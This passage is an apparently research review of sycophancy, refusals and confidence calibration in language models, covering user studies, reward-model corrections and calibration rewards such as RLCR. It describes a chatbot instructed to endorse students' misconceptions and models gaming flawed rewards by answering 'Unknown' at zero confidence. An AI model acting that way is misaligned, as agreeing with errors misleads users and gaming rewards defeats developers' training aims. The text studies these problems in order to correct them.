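An assistant can also mislead people by confirming what they already believe. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 undergraduates two faulty machine-learning programs to fix, with a different chatbot to help with each. Both ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same notes on the student's misconceptions. The researchers instructed one chatbot to support the student's ideas, right or wrong. The other, without that instruction, tended to correct mistakes.

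The researchers scored each repaired program on a scale where 0% is the faulty version and 100% is the best fix. Students averaged 49.3% with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one, though results varied widely between students. Those with the sycophantic chatbot spent more of their time following bad advice and were less likely to lose their misconceptions.

The students still rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. With only 24 people, the study could have missed a small difference in ratings, but the gap in results was large. A developer looking only at the ratings would have had little reason to prefer the chatbot that helped.

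When the sycophantic chatbot agreed with a student's wrong idea about a program, it seemed to confirm the idea independently, so the student would reasonably become surer of it. In quizzes before and after each task, students' beliefs, weighted by how sure they were, improved less with the sycophantic chatbot. The number of correct beliefs did not differ detectably, so the chatbot may have mostly affected how sure students were.

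### Refusals compared with wrong answers

An assistant can also decline to answer when it lacks the information. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate an AI's replies to 18 general questions. For one group, half of the replies were right and half were wrong. For the other groups, two or four of the replies were refusals, with or without a short reason, and the rest were split equally between right and wrong.

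People were most satisfied with right answers, less satisfied with wrong answers, and least satisfied with refusals. The published differences imply average satisfaction of about 3.8, 3.0 and 1.4 on a five-point scale. People rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones, but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals.

These results don't establish that people knowingly prefer falsehoods. The accuracy ratings imply an average of about 3.9 for right answers and about 3.1 for wrong ones, the latter near the middle of the scale. Many participants probably thought a wrong answer might well be true, and an answer that might be true is more useful than none. The questions also weren't their own, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them.

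When refusals were rare, giving a reason for them raised satisfaction. "I'm unable to answer that question" scored 1.2, and adding that the AI had found too little or conflicting information raised the score to 1.9. When four of the 18 replies were refusals, giving a reason made no clear difference.

When an AI refused some questions, people rated its remaining answers as no more accurate than those of an AI that never refused. Half of the remaining answers were false, so it would have been a mistake, though a reasonable one, to infer from the refusals that the AI answered only when it had good grounds.

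Overall ratings of the AI didn't differ between the groups either. Users were dissatisfied with individual refusals, but not with the system as a whole. A developer who asked users to rate the assistant after a session might therefore see no penalty for refusing, while a developer who collected ratings of single replies, as is usual for preference data, would see a large penalty.

Nahar and colleagues didn't test hedged answers. An answer like "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" would probably satisfy people more than a refusal, because it still gives them a possible answer. Whether it would satisfy them as much as a wrong answer stated without hedging is unknown.

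### How misplaced trust can return to training

If people trust a confident answer that is wrong, they may rate it highly. When a developer trains on those ratings, the next model becomes more likely to answer in the same way. This can happen even if users don't prefer false answers, because they may rate an answer before they discover its errors.

A made-up example shows how much depends on discovery. Suppose a model's answer to some kind of question is right 60% of the time. Users approve of the plain version 80% of the time, unless they discover that it is wrong, in which case they never approve. They approve of the hedged version 60% of the time, or 40% if they discover an error, because the hedge had warned them. If users discover a share d of the errors before rating, average approval is

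plain: 0.8 − 0.32d

hedged: 0.6 − 0.08d

With these numbers, the hedged version gets more approval only if d is above 0.83, meaning that users catch more than five in six errors before rating. If they caught half, the plain version would get 64% approval to the hedged version's 56%, and training would favour the plain version.

Researchers have measured some links of this loop much better than others:

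| Link | How well measured | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People trust answers that sound sure, including wrong ones | Well, in experiments | Zhou and colleagues; Steyvers and colleagues |
| People approve of answers that have misled them | In part | Bo and colleagues on ratings; Nahar and colleagues on satisfaction; Sharma and colleagues on thumbs |
| Developers train on user approval | Disclosed in one case, but not its weight | OpenAI on the GPT-4o update |
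| Reward models score hedged answers lower | Well, for open models | Zhou and colleagues; Fein and colleagues |
| Training on such rewards makes wording more confident | Weakly | Zhou and colleagues on GPT-3 |
| The trained model's errors convince more people | In one study of small models | Wen and colleagues |

The second link is the least certain of those that involve people. The thumbs data from Claude's users may be skewed, because users choose which conversations to rate. Equal ratings, like those from Bo and colleagues' students, would remove the incentive to correct people, but wouldn't by themselves make a model more sycophantic. Nahar and colleagues found a preference for wrong answers over refusals. They argue that such preferences could teach a model to guess, but they didn't train one to test this.

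The evidence for the links in this loop also comes from different systems. Wen and colleagues came closest to testing the loop in a single experiment, but they used paid evaluators and only one round of training. No study described here has trained a model on the approval of misled users and then measured how the next users responded to its hedges and plain statements.

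## Changing feedback and rewards so that confidence tracks accuracy

A developer who wants a model's confidence to match its accuracy can change how people rate answers, correct the reward model that learns from those ratings, or reward accurate confidence directly. They can also reword the finished answers without changing the training. Researchers have tested rewards for accurate confidence on trained models, but they have studied the effects of better ratings much less.

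### Better ratings

Most proposals for better ratings try to help raters see whether an answer is right. The studies of raters offer some support for this:

| Change | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Give raters a reference answer | People with a reference judged hedged answers about as accurately as plain ones | A comparison with people who had no reference |
| Allow more time to check | Evaluators with three minutes per answer accepted many persuasive errors | A test that varies the time for the same answers |
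| Use expert raters | Wu and Aji's experts caught blatant errors that crowdworkers missed | A test of whether experts prefer hedges only where they are justified |
| Score accuracy separately from style | Wu and Aji's crowdworkers still missed errors when asked only about accuracy | A test that combines separate scores with proper checking |

A separate accuracy score probably helps only if raters look for errors first, as Hosking and colleagues' results suggest. None of these studies trained a model on the better ratings, so the effect of those ratings on a model's confidence is unknown.

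Experts can also write down their criteria, which an AI judge can then apply to any number of answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built RubricsTree, a set of more than 100 yes-or-no checks for health advice. A physician-led panel of experts developed the checks from 4,000 real user questions. For each new question, a language model picks the relevant checks, and the answer's score is the weighted share it passes. In a test, RubricsTree agreed with six other experts far better than an existing automatic method did (kappa of 0.79 against 0.43).

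Using RubricsTree as a reward in reinforcement learning raised the HealthBench scores of Qwen models by up to 66.7% in relative terms. Some of HealthBench's criteria concern hedging, but the overall score doesn't show whether the models hedged in the right places. A check such as "says that the evidence is mixed" could reward a justified hedge directly, if the AI judge applies it only where the evidence is mixed.

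Developers also need to tell raters and AI judges how a doubtful answer should sound. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The February 2025 version, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, meaning a default that users and developers can override. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec, which also covers honesty and factuality. But a written rule changes a model only if training follows the rule, so a reward model that penalises "I'm not sure" will work against the guideline.

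### Correcting the reward model

Leng and colleagues proposed two ways to counter reward models' preference for high confidence scores. Both build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for RLHF.

PPO-M changes the reward model:

1. Take pairs of answers in which the chosen one is clearly better than the rejected one.
2. Add an instruction to state confidence, and make two copies of each answer, one with a random high confidence score and one with a random low score.
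3. Train the existing reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on the chosen answer and low confidence on the rejected one.
4. Use the corrected reward model in PPO.

The loss in the third step has the same form as the usual one for reward models:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

Each part of the loss compares two copies of the same answer, so it has little direct effect on which of two different answers the model scores higher. In Leng and colleagues' test, the corrected reward model scored chosen answers above rejected ones about as often as before.

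PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores during training:

1. Ask for a confidence score in some of the prompts.
2. Remove the confidence score from the answer and have the reward model score what is left.
3. Compare this score with a running average of recent scores.
4. Raise the reward if the model was confident in an above-average answer or doubtful about a below-average one, and lower it in the opposite cases.

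With confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula is:

reward = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

If the running average is 1, for example, the rewards are:

| Score without the confidence statement | Reward at 90% confidence | Reward at 50% | Reward at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The formula has two weaknesses. First, the reward is linear in confidence, so a moderate figure is never the best choice. A model maximizes its reward by stating 100% when its expected score is above average and 0% when it is below. Second, every answer given at 0% confidence receives the running average, so a bad answer gets the same reward as a mediocre one.

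Neither method needs anyone to mark answers right or wrong. This makes them easy to add to existing training, but they also inherit the raters' mistakes. If raters chose a false answer stated confidently, PPO-M trains the reward model to favour high confidence in it.

Leng and colleagues tested both methods on versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using six sets of questions. The table gives Llama's simple averages over the six sets when it answered without first reasoning step by step.

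| Training | Calibration error | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.43 | 0.55 | 51% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.41 | 0.55 | 54% |
| PPO with confidence prompts, uncorrected reward model | 0.46 | 0.51 | 54% |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 0.56 | 54% |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 0.54 | 54% |

The method in the third row and PPO-M used the same prompts and differed only in the reward model. With the uncorrected reward model, calibration was worse, and confidence separated right from wrong answers barely better than chance. This is fairly direct evidence that a reward model's bias towards high confidence carries over to the confidence a trained model states.

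Both methods lowered the calibration error for both Mistral and Llama on all six sets compared with ordinary PPO. But discrimination hardly changed, so the methods seem mostly to have made the models less confident in general, without making them better at spotting their own mistakes. The error also varied widely between sets. With PPO-M, Llama's was 0.03 on science questions and 0.84 on school mathematics, where it got only 12% of the answers right.

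PPO-M and PPO-C had small side effects on the quality of Llama's responses. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, Llama scored 8.00 with ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests, the scores were 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7. Leng and colleagues also found MT-Bench scores tended to fall as they added the confidence instruction to more training prompts, probably because the prompts became less varied.

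Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without training it further. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, and calculates the reward from that list. Fein and colleagues gave it many pairs of identical answers, one direct and one beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They averaged the lists for each kind, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, *p*, is a direction that represents hedging. For any new answer with the list *h*, they then remove the part that lies in this direction:

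h_new = h − α × (p · h) × p

The product p · h measures how much of *h* lies in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. For example, if each list had only two numbers, with *p* = (1, 0) and *h* = (−3, 2), then p · h would be −3 and full removal would leave (0, 2). The reward model calculates the reward from this new list.

The correction reduced the penalty on hedging in all five reward models. All five now preferred direct answers on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers on questions where they ranked them wrongly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Where the original and corrected models disagreed on that test, the corrected models preferred answers that expressed more uncertainty, according to GPT-5.1.

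Removing the preference for confidence labels, such as "confidence: high", required more care. The table shows the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it had answered the question correctly.

| Reward model | No correction | Half strength (α = 0.5) | Full strength (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
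| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

For the two Llama models, full strength removed useful information along with the bias. At α = 1.5, the correlation was close to zero in all five models. A developer would therefore need questions with known answers to choose the strength separately for each reward model.

The same approach failed for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model could answer, the model favoured agreement 24% to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Removing the general penalty on hedging could therefore leave a reward model that still favours confident agreement with a mistaken user.

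The experiments cover only reward models, so it is still unknown whether a language model trained on the corrected rewards would hedge in the right places.

### Rewarding honest confidence

For questions with checkable answers, a developer can skip the reward model and reward calibration directly. Suppose a model gives an answer that has a chance *p* of being right and states a confidence *q*. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the average penalty is:

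p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

Stated confidence affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* equals *p*, so honest confidence gives the lowest penalty. The table shows this for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct. It also gives the average reward, with and without the Brier penalty, if the model earns 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one.

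| Stated confidence | Average Brier penalty | Reward for correctness only | Correctness minus Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

A reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so it does nothing to correct overstated confidence. With the Brier penalty, a model that has a 60% chance of being correct scores best on average by stating 60%.

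The Brier penalty would not work on its own, because a model could avoid it by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. The reward for correctness removes this incentive. A model that has probability p of being right, and reports p as its confidence, earns p − p × (1 − p) = p² on average. This is never below the zero that a deliberately wrong answer earns, and it rises with p, so the model also has a reason to give its best answer.

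*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses this combined reward in a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about the question, answers it, considers how uncertain the answer is, and states its confidence as a number. Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that normally require two relevant paragraphs to answer. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

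They compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning for correctness, and with a second language model trained to estimate whether the first model's answers were right. The last two columns show averages over six question sets not used in training, on subjects including trivia, science and mathematics.

| Method | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | Discrimination, training task | Calibration error, other tasks | Discrimination, other tasks |
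|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR cut the calibration error on the training task from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The drop in calibration error is presumably the reduction of "up to 90 percent" that MIT EECS reports in *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*. In a separate run on mathematics problems, the error fell less, from 0.26 to 0.10.

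The improvement in discrimination may matter more to users than the calibration error. After training for correctness alone, the model's stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. With RLCR, it became moderately useful for this, even on unfamiliar tasks. Choosing the answer with the highest stated confidence from several attempts at the same question also improved accuracy.

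### Loopholes and leanings in the reward

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that a model can gain by giving up on hard questions if the Brier penalty is too large relative to the reward for correctness. If the penalty counts double, a model that honestly reports its chance *p* of being correct earns an average of p − 2p × (1 − p), or p × (2p − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 0.5. At 30%, for example, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns zero.

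Tan and colleagues trained three small models with a range of rewards. These are the accuracies of one of them, Qwen 2.5 3B, on questions similar to those used for RLCR:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
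| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, accuracy fell by more than half on hard questions but by only about a sixth on easy ones, as expected from the formula. In some runs with flawed rewards, the model gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But a loophole in the formula doesn't always affect training. On one set of mathematics problems, the double penalty made almost no difference, although the model solved only about a third of the hard problems.

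A reward can also penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. The Brier penalty treats them equally. If the true chance is 60%, stating either 80% or 40% lowers the average reward by 0.04 compared with stating 60%. Another reward that Tan and colleagues tested gives *q* for a right answer and *q* + log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. Stating 60% still earns the highest average reward, but stating 80% now lowers it by 0.077 and stating 40% by only 0.038. A developer might want that in medicine, where a confident mistake can do more harm than needless doubt.

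In general, models trained only for correctness were the most overconfident, and those penalized more heavily for overconfidence were less confident. The one exception was a model that often failed to give its answers in the required format.

Accuracy was mostly similar across the rewards without a loophole, but the reward that penalized overconfidence most led to poor results on a harder set of mathematics problems. Qwen 2.5 3B trained with it got 33% of the easy problems in that set right, compared with 53% after training for correctness alone. In theory, the reward gave no incentive to answer wrongly, so it may have been harder to learn from.

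Tan and colleagues also link these rewards to the exam-style penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose for wrong answers. Averaging such penalties over many confidence thresholds produces a reward that a model maximizes, on average, by stating its actual confidence.

Newer methods build on the same ideas. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *UCPO* (2026) tries to prevent this kind of cheating by ranking definite and uncertain answers separately.

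### Putting confidence into words

These rewards train a model to state its confidence as a number, but most chat answers express doubt in words. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) use a method called RLMF, which first trains the model's numerical confidence and then turns the numbers into hedges.

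RLMF mainly aims to match a model's stated confidence to its internal confidence, which Liu and colleagues estimate from how consistently the model answers the same question. They call this faithful calibration. A model that named Sydney as Australia's capital on every attempt and claimed to be certain would be perfectly faithful but wrong. The reward therefore also includes smaller terms for correctness and ordinary calibration.

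The method works in these steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a question, with a confidence score for each sentence.
2. The training program compares each score with the model's internal confidence in that sentence and finds the share of scores that are close enough.
3. The model predicts this share for its own answer.
4. Answers with better than average scores count for more in training, especially if the model's prediction was accurate.
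5. After training, another language model rewrites each answer with hedges that suit the confidence scores, the audience and the style.

In the fourth step, the training program multiplies part of the learning signal by 1 + Z, where Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)². If 80% of the scores are close enough, the factor is 1.96 when the model predicted 60% and 1.36 when it predicted 0%.

Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 trivia questions and tested them on ten datasets, including mathematics. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 is best. The Brier scores here compare internal confidence with accuracy.

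| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| With RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| With RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

After the rewriting step, faithfulness was 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen, so turning the numbers into words reduced it little. With a prompt designed to encourage faithful hedging, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, though these larger models were still far more accurate than Llama and Qwen, at 69% and 78%.

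Llama's results also show that stated confidence can become more faithful while internal confidence becomes a worse guide to accuracy. Both happened under RLMF, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. A user deciding whether to trust an answer would care more about how well confidence predicts accuracy.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* describes a way to reword answers without training the language model that wrote them. It begins by estimating confidence, either from the wording, from token probabilities or from how often 20 attempts at the question agree. It then corrects the estimate using questions with known answers:

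corrected confidence = σ(w × log(c / (1 − c)) + b)

Here *c* is the original estimate, and *w* and *b* are numbers fitted to the known answers. For example, with *w* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%. The program then looks up hedges that convey roughly the corrected confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer using them.

The list of hedges came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Three smaller language models, in place of human readers, estimated how confident each hedge sounds. Across five models and three sets of questions, the rewording cut the calibration error by up to 58%. Looking up hedges in the list worked better than letting the rewriting model choose its own words for the corrected confidence. This fits Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' finding that models often pick the wrong word for a given number.

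The calibration results are based on how confident the answers sound to language models simulating human readers. The researchers checked the models' judgments against a set of human ratings, but the hedges might still need adjusting for particular audiences, especially in other languages.

### New tasks and longer answers

Calibration often gets worse on unfamiliar tasks. RLCR's calibration error on other tasks was 0.21, less than half that of ordinary training but seven times its error on the training task. When Damani and colleagues added a short imitation stage before RLCR on mathematics problems, calibration improved, but accuracy on other subjects fell significantly. They suspect the extra stage made the model forget some of what it knew.

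Rewording transfers unevenly too. When the correction was fitted on questions from the same set as the test questions, it reduced calibration error by an average of 38% to 59%, depending on the set and the source of the confidence estimate. When it was fitted on a different set, the average reduction was 12% to 62%. Fitting on a different set sometimes worked better than fitting on the test set's own questions. This happened when the test set had too little consistent overconfidence or underconfidence to learn from, while the other set had more.

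All rewards for correctness depend on accurate grading. Damani and colleagues marked an answer to their training questions correct only if it exactly matched the expected text. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, but the grader rejects one in ten right answers because of their wording. The model is rewarded for only 72% of its answers, so it learns to state 72% confidence when it should state 80%. A grader that accepted wrong answers would make the model overconfident.

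Long answers are harder to grade because they mix true, false and debatable statements. Tan and colleagues describe an approach in which the model attaches a confidence score to each sentence and is rewarded according to whether a judge finds the sentence true. But if an AI judge makes the same mistakes as the model, training will reward confidence in those mistakes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that automatic judges may make related errors. Its check of long answers found only five claims contradicted by the evidence, too few to show much about confident mistakes. It also leaves out subjective advice and claims whose truth changes over time, although people often ask chat assistants about both.

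### Whether users prefer calibrated answers

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence* points out that people may put too much trust in a precise confidence figure, even when such figures are accurate on average. Hedges have the opposite drawback, because they put people off right answers. Better discrimination would help with both problems, because the model could then express doubt only about the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

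There is little evidence on whether users would prefer a calibrated model. In Liu and colleagues' human evaluation, people preferred RLMF's hedges to those of an earlier method about 96% of the time, judging them on variety, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability. But both methods hedge, so the result doesn't show how people would choose between a hedged answer and a plain one. Leng and colleagues' conversation tests came closer to testing that choice, but used AI judges instead of people.

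The indirect evidence is mixed. Gaertig and Simmons's participants accepted forecasts with precise statements of uncertainty, but Chatbot Arena's voters tended to mark down answers that admitted uncertainty. In a direct test, people would use a calibrated model and an overconfident one for their own questions, then say which they preferred, both before and after learning which answers were wrong. If they preferred the calibrated model only afterwards, a developer who collected ratings straight after each answer would still have a reason to train the model to express less doubt.
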